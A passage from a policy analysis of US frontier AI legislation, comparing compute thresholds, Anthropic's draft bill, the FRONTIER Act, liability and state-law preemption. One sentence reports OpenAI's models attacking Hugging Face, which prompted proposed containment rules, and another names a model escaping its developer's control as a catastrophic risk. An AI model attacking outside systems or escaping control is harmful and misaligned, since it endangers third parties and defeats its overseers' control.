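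The lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, also covers more of the leading companies' own models. A developer might have one model above 10^26 and several capable ones below it, as Anthropic's recent models suggest. Under the framework, a company would have to publish a system card for a new model above 10^25 if it was materially more capable than the company's earlier ones in a dangerous area. If the threshold were 10^26, a company's most dangerous model could be exempt from this duty because it was trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 therefore matters for large companies but not for a start-up too small to meet the size test.

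A threshold at a tenth of Sacks's figure for leading models would be 10^26, the same as in California and New York. That would answer the complaint that the threshold is far from the frontier, but it would still miss capable models trained with less compute. The size test wouldn't solve this either, because it exempts small developers even if their models are dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may eventually need less compute, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

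Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic already tests its models and publishes risk reports, so it would have less to change than a company that reached the threshold later. Huxiu argues that the rules would raise the cost of entering the market and reassure investors before Anthropic's share sale. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology start-ups, and would benefit if they faced fewer rules. These interests are reasons to check the arguments, but they don't show whether the arguments are right. For example, the size test exempts most start-ups whatever Anthropic's motives are.

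### Replacing the threshold with liability

Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, that Sacks would prefer to discipline AI companies through product liability instead of an approval regime. Companies would pay when their products caused harm, so legislators would not need to choose or update a compute threshold. The EU will have both systems from 9 December 2026, when its new strict liability rules for products start.

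Liability would apply even to a small, efficient developer that no threshold covered. But a company with $20 million in revenue could not pay for $1 billion of damage, so it has much less reason than a richer company to prevent such a disaster for fear of a lawsuit. Victims would also have to trace the harm to a particular model. Liability can add to duties that apply before release, but it is a poor replacement for them when the harm could exceed the developer's assets.

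### Bills in Congress

The main alternative to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Lori Trahan and other members introduced on 23 July 2026. It would set national rules on risk management, independent audits and incident reports, and its requirements would vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

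After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The FRONTIER Act would set standards or licensing requirements for independent evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would let them certify themselves, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The Commerce Department would administer Anthropic's draft but could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Hashim prefers the draft on some other points, including company security and the risks of automated AI research.

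Anthropic's draft would also make it difficult to block a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and that the possible harm was as large as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. A lower compute threshold would bring more models under these rules but would not make any of them easier to block.

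Both bills would also override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California and New York. California could still review its definitions every year, but it could not enforce most of what it recommended. A discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls 27-fold in that time. A federal law that blocks the states for three years therefore needs its own way to revise the threshold.

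In its June framework, Anthropic said that Congress should override state laws only if it passed rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. This position was more cautious than the one in Anthropic's draft. After the criticism in October, Cimino said the draft's wording on state laws was not precise enough and that Anthropic would revise it.

If a federal law fixed its threshold in the text, Congress would have to pass another bill to change it, and is unlikely to do so quickly. By 17 September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

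### Legal certainty against speed

A developer needs to know the threshold when it commits chips to a training run. Legislators can ensure this by applying a new threshold only to runs that start at least six months after it is announced. Some developers might hurry to start before the deadline, and methods would keep improving in the meantime. But at threefold gains a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls only 1.7-fold in six months, far less than the 16-fold it fell while the EU's threshold stayed the same. A notice period therefore does little harm if someone revises the threshold regularly.

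Companies also want protection against officials who might use a flexible rule to punish them. Anthropic has particular reason to worry after its dispute with the Pentagon, and its draft would bar every agency except the Commerce Department from seeking to suspend a model. A general compute threshold is harder to misuse than a power to designate individual models, because an official who lowers it to cover one company also covers that company's rivals.

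Legislators can let an agency move the threshold within limits. They could let it choose a threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, require it to publish its reasons each year, and allow developers to appeal to a court. If the agency missed its deadline, a formula could set the threshold instead. Companies would know what range to plan for, and the threshold could change without a new law every time training methods improved.

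The case for letting an agency move the threshold is strongest when the duties are light, as they are for small developers under SB 53. Yet while California's legislators were lightening the duties in that law, they also removed the Attorney General's power to move the threshold. They therefore gave up quick revision in a case where a mistaken threshold would have burdened developers relatively little.
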